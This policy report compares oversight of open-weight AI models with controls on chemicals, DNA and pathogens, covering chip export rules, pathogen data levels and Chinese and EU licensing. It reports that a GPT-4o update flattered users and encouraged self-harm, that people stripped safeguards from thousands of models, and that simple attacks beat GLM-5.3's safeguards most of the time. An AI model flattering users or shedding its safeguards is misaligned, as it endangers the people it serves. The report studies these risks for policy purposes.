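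A broader federal licence would have made it easier to prosecute Zhu, but officials would still have had to find his laboratory. A register of laboratories or AI models lists only the people who come forward. Officials learn of the rest from people doing other work, such as a building inspector in Reedley or a hospital technician who finds a select agent in a patient's sample. These people need to recognise what they have found and know an authority that will act on it. H.R. 3099, another bill before Congress, would train local police and emergency workers to recognise serious health threats. But training would not have been enough in Reedley, where Harper reported the laboratory and local officials then had to deal with it largely on their own.

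## How do open-weight AI models differ from chemicals, DNA and pathogens?

The laboratory in Reedley filled a warehouse, and a building inspector noticed it from outside. A copy of an AI model is a file, so it can't be spotted that way. Oversight therefore has to start from the people and companies that make, alter and pass on these files, and their numbers vary enormously.

### Few developers, many modifiers

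Besides the original developers and hosts, two other groups handle open-weight models. Modifiers change them, for example by training them further on their own data, and private users run them on computers they control.

Few organisations have the money, computing power and staff to train a leading model. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) cites a count of 59 significant AI models from the United States in 2025, 35 from China and one each from France and the UK. The count includes closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private, and there are fewer companies than models because some companies made several. Most of the capable open-weight models are Chinese. Hedlin names GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, which come from four different companies. Such companies need not be very large, as Z.ai, which develops the GLM models,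 had revenue of only $105 million in 2025, according to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

Modifying a published model costs far less than training one, so many more people do it. Hugging Face, the main site where developers publish open-weight models, held more than 200,000 text-generation models in July 2025, according to the Centre for Future Generations. Most people who modify models have ordinary aims, such as adapting a model to a particular task. But *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) reports that people have altered thousands of text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Modified open-weight image models have also become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

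Hosts include download sites such as Hugging Face, developers that run their own models for customers, and cloud companies that run models made by others. They are probably far fewer than modifiers, because serving a large model to many customers takes expensive hardware. CAISI's testers downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from Hugging Face and ran them on their own cloud servers, so they did not need a company to run the model for them. They warned that tests through a hosting service might give different results, especially on safeguards.

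Private users are the hardest group to count. Casper and colleagues report that OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b alone had more than 3 million downloads a month from Hugging Face. This figure could overstate the number of users, because one person may download a file many times, or understate it, because people can pass copies on. The largest models need specialised hardware, but some smaller ones run on a personal device.

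The original developers of leading models are fewer than the roughly 200 sellers of gene-length DNA, while private users of the models far outnumber the roughly 45,000 American chemical facilities. A government could watch the developers in its territory as closely as inspectors watch the most dangerous chemical plants. But developers control the supply of a model only until they publish its weights, because anyone who modifies or hosts the model can then supply it without their help. Licence terms do little to change this. Meta's licence prohibited military use of its open-weight models, yet the Centre for Future Generations cites allegations that they were used for Chinese military purposes.

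### Small groups that build biological tools

Biological design tools are an exception to the rule that original developers are few. University groups commonly build them, according to *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025). These narrow AI systems are trained on biological data and predict or design proteins, genetic sequences and similar structures. Researchers have used them to design antibodies and antivenoms, but some could also help make a pathogen more dangerous.

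RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience assessed 57 of the most advanced AI biological tools. They rated 13 (23%) as high concern and another 15 as needing case-by-case review, according to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*. Eight of the 13 are open source, and only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025, according to Stewart's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination*. The share rated high concern is probably not typical of the whole field, because the assessment focused on advanced tools.

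One possible safeguard is managed access, in which users run a tool on its developer's servers and never receive the weights, so the developer can see and limit what they do. Rivera thinks this would cost more than most academic groups can afford and is probably not the right approach for current tools, partly because security experts have not specified which threats developers should guard against. More capable tools may soon justify it.

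Many developers doubt that the tools themselves need controls. At a workshop in January 2025, several protein designers argued that a design does no harm until somebody makes it, and that finding one that works still takes a lot of laboratory testing. Rivera accepts both points but expects designs to need less testing as the tools improve, and would rather catch a threat at the design stage. Steph Guerra, who led a RAND study of the subject, told Axios that AI has not yet crossed most of the dangerous thresholds in biology (*A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons*, 2026). But Guerra is more worried about open tools and data, including those from universities, than about drug companies' proprietary ones.

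Rules written for chatbots may not cover biological AI tools. Governments have used the computing power used in training as a sign of how capable a chatbot is, but GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* points out that nobody knows how well this works for biology. A small specialised model could be risky and still fall below a computing-power threshold.

General-purpose models also make biological tools easier to use. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports that AI agents can already choose and operate several of these tools. The brief warns that general-purpose models may increasingly reproduce some of what restricted tools do, which would make limiting access to those tools less effective.

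### How far behind are open-weight models?

The leading open-weight models are now only months behind the best closed ones. In July 2026, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a study by the UK's AI Security Institute, put the lag in cyber skills at four to seven months, down from six to ten months for most of 2025.

The institute gave models 70 short tasks that test particular skills and had them attack simulated computer networks from start to finish. It then compared their release dates with those of earlier closed models that had similar results. CAISI made the same kind of comparison for overall ability, which includes software, science and mathematics. The closed models in the table come from OpenAI (GPT) and Anthropic (Opus).

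| Open-weight model | What the testers measured | Closed model with similar results | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | 5 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Attacks on simulated networks (AISI) | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | Overall ability (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |

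AISI considers the network result weaker evidence because the test used only a few simulated networks. AISI also made no special effort to improve the open-weight models' performance, so it probably underestimated them slightly. According to the newsletter *Five Things (June 5, 2026)*, Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models have lagged by about four months in general ability since January 2026, based on a generous definition of catching up.

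Stronger open-weight models have appeared since those tests. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, came out in July 2026. UK AISI and CAISI, the British and American government institutes, tested it on a simulated 32-step attack (*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities*, 2026). It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models, and it completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. The simulated network had no active defenders, so the result is better evidence about small, weakly protected systems than about well-guarded ones.

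Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August. In September CAISI found it to be the most cyber-capable open-weight model, according to *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026). The security firm Irregular had it attempt 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three at least once, according to *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (AsiaOne, 2026). That was Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, but the leading closed models did better.

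Fasano and colleagues, who work for Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, report that GLM-5.3 is good at building complete exploits (programs that take advantage of a software flaw) without human help. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model that could build sophisticated ones. In its July study, AISI declined to predict whether open-weight models would repeat that jump in ability. GLM-5.3 seems to have repeated at least part of it within about four months.

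The lag of four to seven months gives defenders time to fix weaknesses before the same abilities become available without safeguards, but regulation usually takes longer. The Senate bill on DNA screening, for example, would give officials a year just to write the rules.

Official results on biology and chemistry are more limited. In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 scored 91% on graduate-level questions in biology, chemistry and physics, about the same as three leading American models (91% to 96%). On harder science problems it scored 75%, compared with 79% to 83% for the American models. These tests measure general scientific knowledge, and making a weapon requires much more than that.

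CAISI also asked GLM-5.2 sensitive biological questions. The model answered more of them than the American models did, and in more detail, but fewer than other Chinese models. CAISI did not check whether the answers were correct, and its assessment includes no separate test on chemical weapons. In *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER*, the biosecurity organisation SecureBio reports that even the most cautious open-weight model refused fewer than half of its dangerous biology questions, while the most cautious model overall refused almost all of them.

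The best models outperform PhD-level experts at answering open-ended questions, writing protocols and solving laboratory problems in chemistry and biology, according to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*. If open-weight models are as close behind in these fields as they are in general ability, they have reached that level or soon will. However, AISI warns that its estimate of how far open-weight models lag in cyber skills cannot be applied to other fields.

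### One copy is enough

Anyone can copy an open-weight model for almost nothing, and the copy works as well as the original. By contrast, a chemical company needs raw materials and equipment to make another tonne of a precursor, and a DNA company has to build every molecule it sells. Pathogens are more like models, since a small sample can grow into a large one, but growing them takes equipment and skill and risks infecting the person doing it.

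Running an open-weight model takes computing power, which costs money, but it is often cheap. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, a long attempt at a simulated attack cost about $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, compared with roughly $85 for two of Anthropic's closed models. Cost will hardly stop a person who needs only one copy, though it might limit someone who wants to run thousands at once.

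Officials also have no inventory of published models to audit. Chemical weapons inspectors can compare a stockpile with what the owner declared or could plausibly use, and a DNA seller can keep a record of each order. Hugging Face can count downloads, but not the copies that people make afterwards. The chemical treaty's test of amounts has no equivalent for model files, because one copy contains everything that a thousand do.

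Pathogen inventories have some of the same weakness. Living samples grow, so counting vials reveals less about what a laboratory could produce than weighing a chemical stock does. Laboratories' own records are also sometimes wrong. Inspectors at a registered laboratory can still open the freezer and compare its contents with the list, but nobody keeps a list of all the computers that hold a published model.

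Someone who has downloaded a model can use it for years without contacting a supplier again. Drug makers, by contrast, use up their precursors and have to buy more, which is why the American action in 1995 could disrupt the methamphetamine market for months. Repeat purchases also give sellers more chances to notice something odd. A DNA customer without a synthesizer has to place a new order for each new design, and deterrence depends partly on the risk of detection each time. With a model, a check at download happens only once, and cutting off the supply later has no effect on people who already have the file.

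Pathogens are the closest comparison to open-weight models, because one stored sample can supply a laboratory for decades. The forgotten smallpox vials that the FDA disclosed in 2014 show how long such material can last. Rules on possessing pathogens are therefore more relevant to AI than rules that apply only to sales. But possession rules depend on finding and inspecting the places where people keep samples, and a model file can be anywhere.

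### After publication

Governments can at least partly reverse the spread of a physical good. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention destroyed the stockpiles they had declared, and a DNA company can stop selling a product. Even a pathogen can become scarce again. After health workers eradicated smallpox, countries reduced the official stocks to those held at two secure sites, one in the United States and one in Russia, though the vials found in 2014 had not been counted.

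Developers of closed models can undo a mistake too. In April 2025 outside testers found that an update to OpenAI's GPT-4o flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI restored an earlier version. As Casper and colleagues point out, it could not have done the same with its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. Hosts can make a model much harder to find by removing it, but they cannot delete the copies people already have.

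DNA screening does not try to undo publication either. The genomes of many dangerous viruses are public, and nobody can withdraw them, so governments concentrate on the companies that turn a sequence into a physical molecule. Model weights are information, like a published genome, but turning them into a working product takes only a suitable computer. For models there is no equivalent of the DNA seller whom every user must go through. (When the harm itself requires a physical material, that material may still have a seller.)

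The developer's last chance to prevent misuse is therefore just before publication. In August 2026, Z.ai held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). This does not seem to have been enough, since attackers using simple techniques got past the safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time in simulated tests by Fasano and colleagues. Casper and colleagues recommend research on staged releases, which would let developers watch for unexpected uses while they can still change their plans.

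Anyone who holds the weights can also remove the safeguards, so CAISI treats its results on GLM-5.2's refusals as a minimum estimate of how easily people could misuse the model. Developers can monitor use, ban customers and fix weaknesses while a model is closed, but they lose these options once they publish the weights.

Under the older regimes, users mostly don't control the safeguards. Chemical sellers check buyers before selling to them, and DNA companies screen orders on their own systems. Pathogen laboratories operate their own locks and alarms, but inspectors can visit to check that they work. The benchtop DNA synthesizer is the closest match to an open-weight model, because its built-in checks must keep working in a machine the customer owns. But its manufacturer can make the hardware hard to tamper with, while anyone who downloads an open-weight model can alter any part of the file.

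Users can weaken safeguards without meaning to. The Centre for Future Generations describes research in which well-meaning users damaged a model's safety training while adapting it for another purpose. It says that standard tests often miss such changes. A rule that punished only deliberately removing safeguards would not cover these cases.

### Safeguards inside the weights

Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, the first stage of training, when developers feed them enormous amounts of text. Removing that knowledge later is difficult, so some researchers try to keep dangerous knowledge out by filtering hazardous documents from the text before pretraining begins. A user who then removes the model's safeguards should gain less.

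Early results for biology are promising. In their review, Casper and colleagues cite two 2025 studies, by Chen and colleagues and by O'Brien and colleagues, in which filtering training data significantly reduced what models knew about topics related to biological risk. In O'Brien's study, filtering took less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. O'Brien is also an author of the review, but it reports failures too. Wallace and colleagues, for example, found filtering ineffective in OpenAI's gpt-oss. It is hard to say why one filter works and another doesn't, because developers often do not publish how much data they removed or how much computing power they used for filtering.

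Filtering seems to work best when it removes a whole field of science or engineering. It does not durably change simpler tendencies, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, and it has failed for some very specialised scientific topics. Nobody yet knows how well it can limit skills with both harmful and useful applications, such as cyber security, where defenders need much of the same knowledge as attackers. This gap is serious because official tests have shown open-weight models catching up most clearly in cyber skills.

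Filtering has drawbacks as well. O'Brien's filter removed many harmless documents along with the hazardous ones, which could make a model less useful to biologists. Filters must also work across many languages and on text whose danger depends on context. A developer may not discover that a filter failed until after a long and expensive training run, and might then have to start again. Models can infer things that no single document states, so a dangerous ability could in principle emerge from data that passed every check.

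Biological design tools are again a harder case because they learn from biological data, which is scarcer than the text available for chatbots. A filter that removes too much could therefore damage useful tools. Rivera considers filtering much less effective than controlling access to the data, especially when the developer then publishes the weights. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (Wei, Che and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to test how robust such measures are by checking what a model understands about viruses after the developer has tried to limit that understanding.

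Other researchers are working on training methods that make a model resist later changes. Casper and colleagues don't expect these methods to create a permanent barrier, because someone with enough data and patience can undo any model's safeguards. The realistic aim is to make this so laborious that fewer people succeed. Similarly, American limits on cold medicine closed many small illegal drug laboratories, while larger producers carried on. For AI, such a barrier would help most against individuals with little skill and least against well-funded groups.

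A filter affects only the model whose developer used it, so someone looking for help with a weapon can choose a capable model without one. Because few developers train the leading general-purpose models, a handful of them could cover most of these models by using filters. But covering biological design tools would require the cooperation of university groups in many countries.

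## Can chips and training data be controlled like precursors?

Nobody can withdraw a model's weights once they are public, but the developer first needs computing power and data to train the model. A government that controlled these inputs, as it controls chemical precursors, might slow even developers who would never filter their data voluntarily.

### Why chips are easier to watch than chemicals

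Training a leading model takes so much arithmetic that developers have to divide the work among many thousands of specialised chips. The chips exchange results constantly, so developers usually pack them into large data centres. Epoch AI measures computing power in equivalents of the H100, a widely used chip from the American company Nvidia. Its best guess is that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100 equivalents at the end of 2025, out of about 16 million running worldwide.

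Only a few companies sell such chips. Nvidia shipped about 65.5% of the computing power that the five main sellers supplied in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. Google, AMD and Amazon, also American, supplied most of the rest, and China's Huawei supplied about 3%. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle own 71% of the world's AI computing power, up from 63% in early 2024. The supply of methamphetamine's key ingredients was about this concentrated in the 1990s, when nine factories made them.

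Large data centres are also hard to hide, whereas an illegal drug laboratory can fit in a kitchen. Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, used satellite images to study one of China's largest AI sites. They estimated that it has roughly 7% of the computing power of Colossus 2 in Tennessee, the world's largest AI data centre.

Another check is whether a buyer has enough electricity to run the chips it orders. Grunewald (2026), in *What's going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, describes a Bangkok company that reportedly received at least $2.5 billion worth of servers. The servers would have needed more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, and all of Thailand has only a few hundred. Chemical weapons inspectors reason the same way when they compare a stockpile with what its owner's business could use. But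 the company reportedly got its servers anyway, so the comparison helps only if someone makes it before the goods leave.

Chips are harder to control than precursors in one respect. Drug makers have to keep buying chemicals, but a chip works for years and can train one model after another, so a developer who loses access to new chips can keep using the old ones.

### What American law restricts

The United States has limited exports of advanced chips to China since October 2022, mainly to keep a military and economic lead over a rival. The controls therefore do not restrict American developers, no matter how dangerous the models they publish are.

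Officials have since tightened some export controls and loosened others. Since November 2023, exporters have needed a licence to send advanced chips to any company based in China, even if the chips go to its offices elsewhere, according to the law firm Greenberg Traurig. In January, a rule in the Federal Register (2026) relaxed the policy for chips below a set level of performance. Officials now review applications to ship these chips from the United States to China case by case, but still refuse re-exports from other countries by default. The rule combines licensing with customer screening by requiring the buyer to check who uses the chips remotely. It also requires an independent laboratory to test every shipment before it leaves the United States.

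Until November 2026, Chinese companies could usually rent the chips they were not allowed to buy. A data centre in Malaysia, for example, could own the chips and let a Chinese developer use them over the internet. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), a Russian report based on *South China Morning Post* coverage, put this rented computing power at about 1 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027. Stanciuc's *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (2026) reports that the release of Kimi K3 in July drew official attention to the practice and that a US agency was mapping it by August.

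The Bureau of Industry and Security, the American export control agency, then issued a rule meant to stop companies from using remote access to get around the limits on shipments (BIS (2026)). It took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main parts:

- Suppliers need a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if they know that it will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or other countries under an American arms embargo.
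- "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of chip speed. Data centres that share work as a single system count together.
- The duty also applies if a data centre starts serving such customers after it has received the chips.
- Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need a licence too, with an exception for buyers that belong to American companies.

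At the H100's published speed, the threshold equals about 760 chips, so small customers fall below it. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) notes that systems for recommending products or posts are also exempt. The same rule formally repealed most of the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which the government had never enforced. The repealed parts included a category that would have put some model weights under export control.

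### How many chips get through?

The rule is too new to have results, and the older limits on shipments did not stop all smuggling. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the US Senate on 3 December 2026 that smugglers were moving the company's chips abroad, and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times' *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling* (2026)). Chris McGuire complains in the Council on Foreign Relations' *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2026) that Huang could not or would not give a number.

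Estimates of chip smuggling into China vary widely with the method. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) searched Chinese government records and Asian trade data for restricted Nvidia chips by name. It found 56 chips bought by Chinese universities and institutes for $1.7 million, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million. Kondi considers the true volume almost certainly higher. *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia* (Juniewicz) instead compared Chinese and Malaysian customs figures. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is more than 200 times the value Kondi documented. Smuggling would explain it, but customs figures often disagree for innocent reasons, so the gap suggests smuggling without proving it.

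Physical audits have not settled the matter either. According to press reports that Grunewald cites, a Singapore company bought at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, and Nvidia's auditors at first could not find about 50,000 of them. Nvidia later said it had located substantially all of them, and the Singapore company denies smuggling. Still, the number initially missing is larger than the roughly 40,000 chips that Grunewald estimates have entered mainland China under the relaxed policy.

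Grunewald thinks smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI computing power. If so, the controls before November missed a large part of the computing power they were meant to deny, even though they covered nearly every seller. The new rule could reach the rented chips, because a data centre stays in one place and its customers can be checked. McGuire calls it a positive step and expects Congress to pass further export measures by the end of 2026. But the political will may not last. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial* (2026) describes a choice between using the controls as leverage in negotiations with China and enforcing them firmly, and presents a middle path as more likely than either.

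### Getting by with fewer chips

Renting chips abroad resembles the move of methamphetamine production to Mexico. The other common form of displacement in the drug trade is switching to a different chemical, and its counterpart in AI is distillation.

In distillation, a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger one. The stronger model's developer has already done much of the trial and error, so the newcomer needs less computing power to reach a similar level. Distillation therefore replaces part of the computing power that chip rules are meant to control with model answers, which those rules do not cover. Companies can try to prevent distillation of closed models by monitoring how customers use them. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, lists a crackdown on distillation among the pressures on Chinese developers. Companies cannot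 monitor open-weight models in this way, because other developers can run them privately. Distillation probably helps followers more than leaders, since someone has to build the stronger model first.

Training also comes to need less computing power without distillation, as researchers find more efficient methods. If a model takes 10,000 H100s three months to train, and better methods halve the number of chips needed every year, then four years later 625 chips could train it in the same time. That is below the threshold in the November rule. Regulators could lower the threshold, but each reduction would extend the rule to more lawful customers.

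Falling costs matter more for some dangers than for others. Chip controls might preserve a country's lead over a rival for a long time, but they can only delay the first open-weight model with a particular dangerous ability, such as giving useful advice on making a weapon.

It is hard to tell how much delay the chip controls have caused. Open-weight models' lag in cyber skills shrank between 2025 and July 2026, although the controls were in force throughout. The lag might have been even shorter without them, and Cottier and Bye blame the controls for Huawei's inferior chips. Ahmed reports that Chinese models may now fall as much as nine months behind. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* accepts that the controls delay competitors but argues that they can no longer determine who leads in AI.

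### Sorting pathogen data by risk

Chip controls are least useful against biological design tools, which are often small enough for a university group to train. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) treats computing power as widely accessible and proposes controlling training data instead. Collecting data on how viruses behave takes money, expertise and laboratory work, so fewer people can supply it.

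There is some evidence that such data matter. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left data on certain viruses out of training, and both models then did worse on tasks involving viruses. Bloomfield and colleagues also cite work by some of their own team in which further training on the missing kind of data improved Evo 2's performance. Leaving data out of an open-weight model therefore offers lasting protection only if other people can't easily get the data.

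The proposal sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDL), according to what a model could learn from them.

| Level | What a model could learn | Main controls |
|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below; the vast majority of biological data | None |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms | Managed access, with activity logs and download limits |
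| BDL-2 | Traits of viruses that could cause pandemics in animals, such as the ability to jump between species | Also proof of identity and hidden marks that help trace leaks |
| BDL-3 | Traits of viruses likely to infect people, such as how easily they spread | Also approval of each use, in a secure computing environment |
| BDL-4 | What makes a potential pandemic virus more dangerous than its natural form | Also screening in advance and closer tracking |

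In the secure environments, researchers would send their code to the data and take away only results that someone had checked. Health researchers in England already analyse patient records this way. The environments should also block the export of weights from models trained on highly hazardous data, so developers could not publish those models as open-weight.

An independent Pathogen Data Board would write the rules. Scientists would classify their data before collecting them, and a committee would review each classification by a guaranteed deadline, with a right of appeal. The rules would bind everyone, unlike the American policy on DNA screening, which applies only to researchers with federal funding.

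The levels resemble the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention. Both systems reserve the strictest controls for a few high-risk items with little everyday use, and leave common ones almost unrestricted. But a chemist can check whether a substance is on a schedule, whereas the levels cover data "reasonably anticipated" to teach a model something dangerous. Bloomfield and colleagues criticise that phrase in existing research rules as too vague. They want the board to replace it with lists of virus families, types of data and quantities. That would make the system more like a schedule, but it would also go out of date sooner.

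The danger of a dataset also depends on what models can do with it. The proposal assumes that measurements of how viruses behave are especially important, yet some models already predict how fit a virus will be from its genetic sequence alone. If more models can do this, the lower levels, which contain much of the data ordinary virologists use, will need stricter controls than the proposal gives them.

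The proposal covers only newly created data, because nobody can recall data people have already copied. A developer could still train on everything published before the rules began. The controls would matter more as new experiments made the old data less complete, but that could take years. Bloomfield and colleagues would also lift the restrictions for any pathogen causing a major outbreak. That is sensible, since health workers need such data fast, but whatever scientists released during the outbreak would stay public afterwards.

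### Which models could each control slow?

The five questions from the background section bring out how differently the two controls work.

| Question | Advanced chips | New pathogen data |
|---|---|---|
| What is controlled? | A physical product and large-scale rental of it | A file, before anyone publishes it |
| Who must act? | Chip exporters and data centres, which lose sales by refusing customers | Scientists who create data and the committees that review their decisions |
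| What share is covered? | Almost all sellers on paper; the amount smuggled is unknown | Nothing yet, and never the data already public |
| What happened to the harm? | Possibly later Chinese models; no measured effect on misuse | No record, only early tests of what models can do without the data |
| What did it cost? | Lost exports, and licences for lawful buyers in five more countries | Probably slower research, plus expensive secure computing |

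Chip controls can delay large general-purpose models from developers in restricted countries, including China, where most capable open-weight models come from. The controls hardly affect people who modify a published model, which takes far less computing power than training one. Developers have made more than 200,000 derivatives of Alibaba's Qwen models alone, according to Just Security. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

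Data controls would most affect future biological design tools. They could also make it harder to add dangerous abilities to tools that are already public, and Bloomfield and colleagues expect this to ease concerns about publishing such models. General-purpose models would be less affected because they learn much of their biology from ordinary text, which the proposal does not restrict. Data controls would not slow the spread of hacking skills either, since models learn these from code and writing about software. Of the two inputs, a government could use only chips to gain time on hacking skills.

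## Can model releases be registered or licensed like laboratories?

After a developer trains a model and before it publishes the weights, it normally holds the only copies. Officials who want to know what the model can do, or to stop its release, need to deal with only one company. China, the European Union and the United States have written rules that affect this stage, and those rules treat open-weight models very differently.

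### China's duty to register

Since 16 October 2026, Chinese companies have had to register certain transfers of technology abroad before making them. China's Ministry of Commerce (商务部, 2026) listed 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. A company must register if it sells ownership of a listed technology to someone abroad, licenses its use abroad, or comes under foreign ownership or control. The ministry can add cases by notice. According to the ministry's spokesperson, companies decide for themselves whether the rule covers a transfer.

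Publishing weights seems to count as licensing, since an open licence lets people in other countries use the model. MiniMax, a Chinese developer, reads the rule that way. A week after the announcement, it told the Hong Kong stock exchange that it had registered the open-source release and overseas licensing of several models, including some unreleased ones (Yicai's *MINIMAX* (第一财经, 2026)).

DeepSeek has registered too, according to Yuyuan Tantian, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster CCTV. *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (Stan, 2026) quotes the account as writing that the two companies "obtained open-source and overseas licensing rights", which suggests that they received a permit. The Chinese original, Yuyuan Tantian's *谭谈：“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (玉渊谭天), says that they completed the registration formalities and then the releases. That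 fits the announcement better, because the announcement requires companies to register but not to wait for approval.

The registration form mainly covers the exporter, the recipient, the destination, the technology and its use, and the expected value of the deal. These details suit a contract between two companies, but a developer that publishes weights has no particular recipient or destination, and usually no price. The ministry's list of questions also leaves out safety tests, so officials learn who is about to publish a model but not how dangerous it is. Advance notice is still useful, because if the ministry passed it on to experts in cyber security or biology, they could test the model or prepare for it before its release.

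The rules also serve economic purposes. Rong (荣, 2026), in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, traces them partly to Manus, a start-up that developed an AI agent in China, moved to Singapore in 2025 and then agreed to sell itself to Meta for at least $2 billion. The Chinese authorities blocked the sale in April 2026. A duty to register changes of ownership would alert them to similar deals earlier.

### An automatic licence for open releases

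Registration is a stopgap while the ministries revise their catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The draft, published on the same day, would ban exports of 14 technologies and restrict 26. Large-model technology would need a licence if it met any one of three tests:

- training took at least 10²⁶ operations (single steps of arithmetic);
- the model has at least 2 trillion parameters, the individual numbers that make up its weights;
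- the model ranks among the top ten in the world.

The first two tests are precise, though officials may have to rely on the developer's own figures. The third is vague. EconoTimes' *China Drafts Controls on 23 AI Technologies, Separates Service Access* (2026) cites a Reuters report that the ranking could concern performance, use or efficiency, and that the draft does not name the rankings that count. Under separate tests for training data, a model trained on what China classes as "important data" would need a licence whatever its size, and companies could not export one trained on "core data".

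Open-weight models would largely escape these limits. Technology that is already public, through an open-source release or an academic paper, falls outside the catalogue. New open-source releases would get an automatic licence. Xinhua reports that this would let companies export almost as soon as they file. Customers abroad could also keep using restricted models through apps and websites, because the technology would stay in China.

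Rong applies the draft to four well-known Chinese models. Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0 each have more than 2 trillion parameters. DeepSeek V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion but ranks in the top ten. All four therefore meet at least one of the draft's tests, but versions of Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and DeepSeek V4-Pro are already public, leaving only ERNIE 5.0, which is closed.

A company could thus face a full licence review for giving its weights to one foreign customer, but would get its licence at once if it gave them to the whole world. This distinction makes sense as industrial policy, since the ministry wants to encourage open-source development. But it is backwards as protection against misuse, because the single customer is known and may be under contract, while nobody can supervise the public.

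Chinese officials had considered stricter options. Reuters reported in July that they had talked to companies including Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced models, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Gradient Flow's *What We Actually Know About China’s AI Export Controls* describes options ranging from light registration of basic tools to keeping the most capable future models inside China.

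One part of the draft could still affect open releases. It would ban exports of technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI, and require a licence for technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. The ministry's spokesperson justified these controls by citing the harm that "non-state actors" could do. But a general-purpose model such as GLM-5.3 can be good at hacking without being a dedicated hacking tool, and the spokesperson did not explain when the controls would cover such a model. If the ban applied, an automatic licence would not help, because companies cannot get a licence for a banned technology.

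The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. There was no sign of a final catalogue by early December, so the duty to register still applied. Once the catalogue takes effect, the automatic licence will matter even if officials never refuse one, because it will give them a procedure for open releases and a list of the companies that make them. They could then start examining applications without building a new system.

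### European duties on powerful open models

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, exempts open models from some duties but withdraws most of these exemptions from the most powerful ones. Its duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. All developers of such models must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of their training data. They must also prepare technical documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model is free and open-source and does not pose "systemic risk".

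The law presumes systemic risk when training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the Chinese figure. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will do so, which may be well before training ends. It must also:

- test the model, including by simulating attempts to misuse it;
- assess and reduce the systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
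- protect the model and its equipment against theft and attack.

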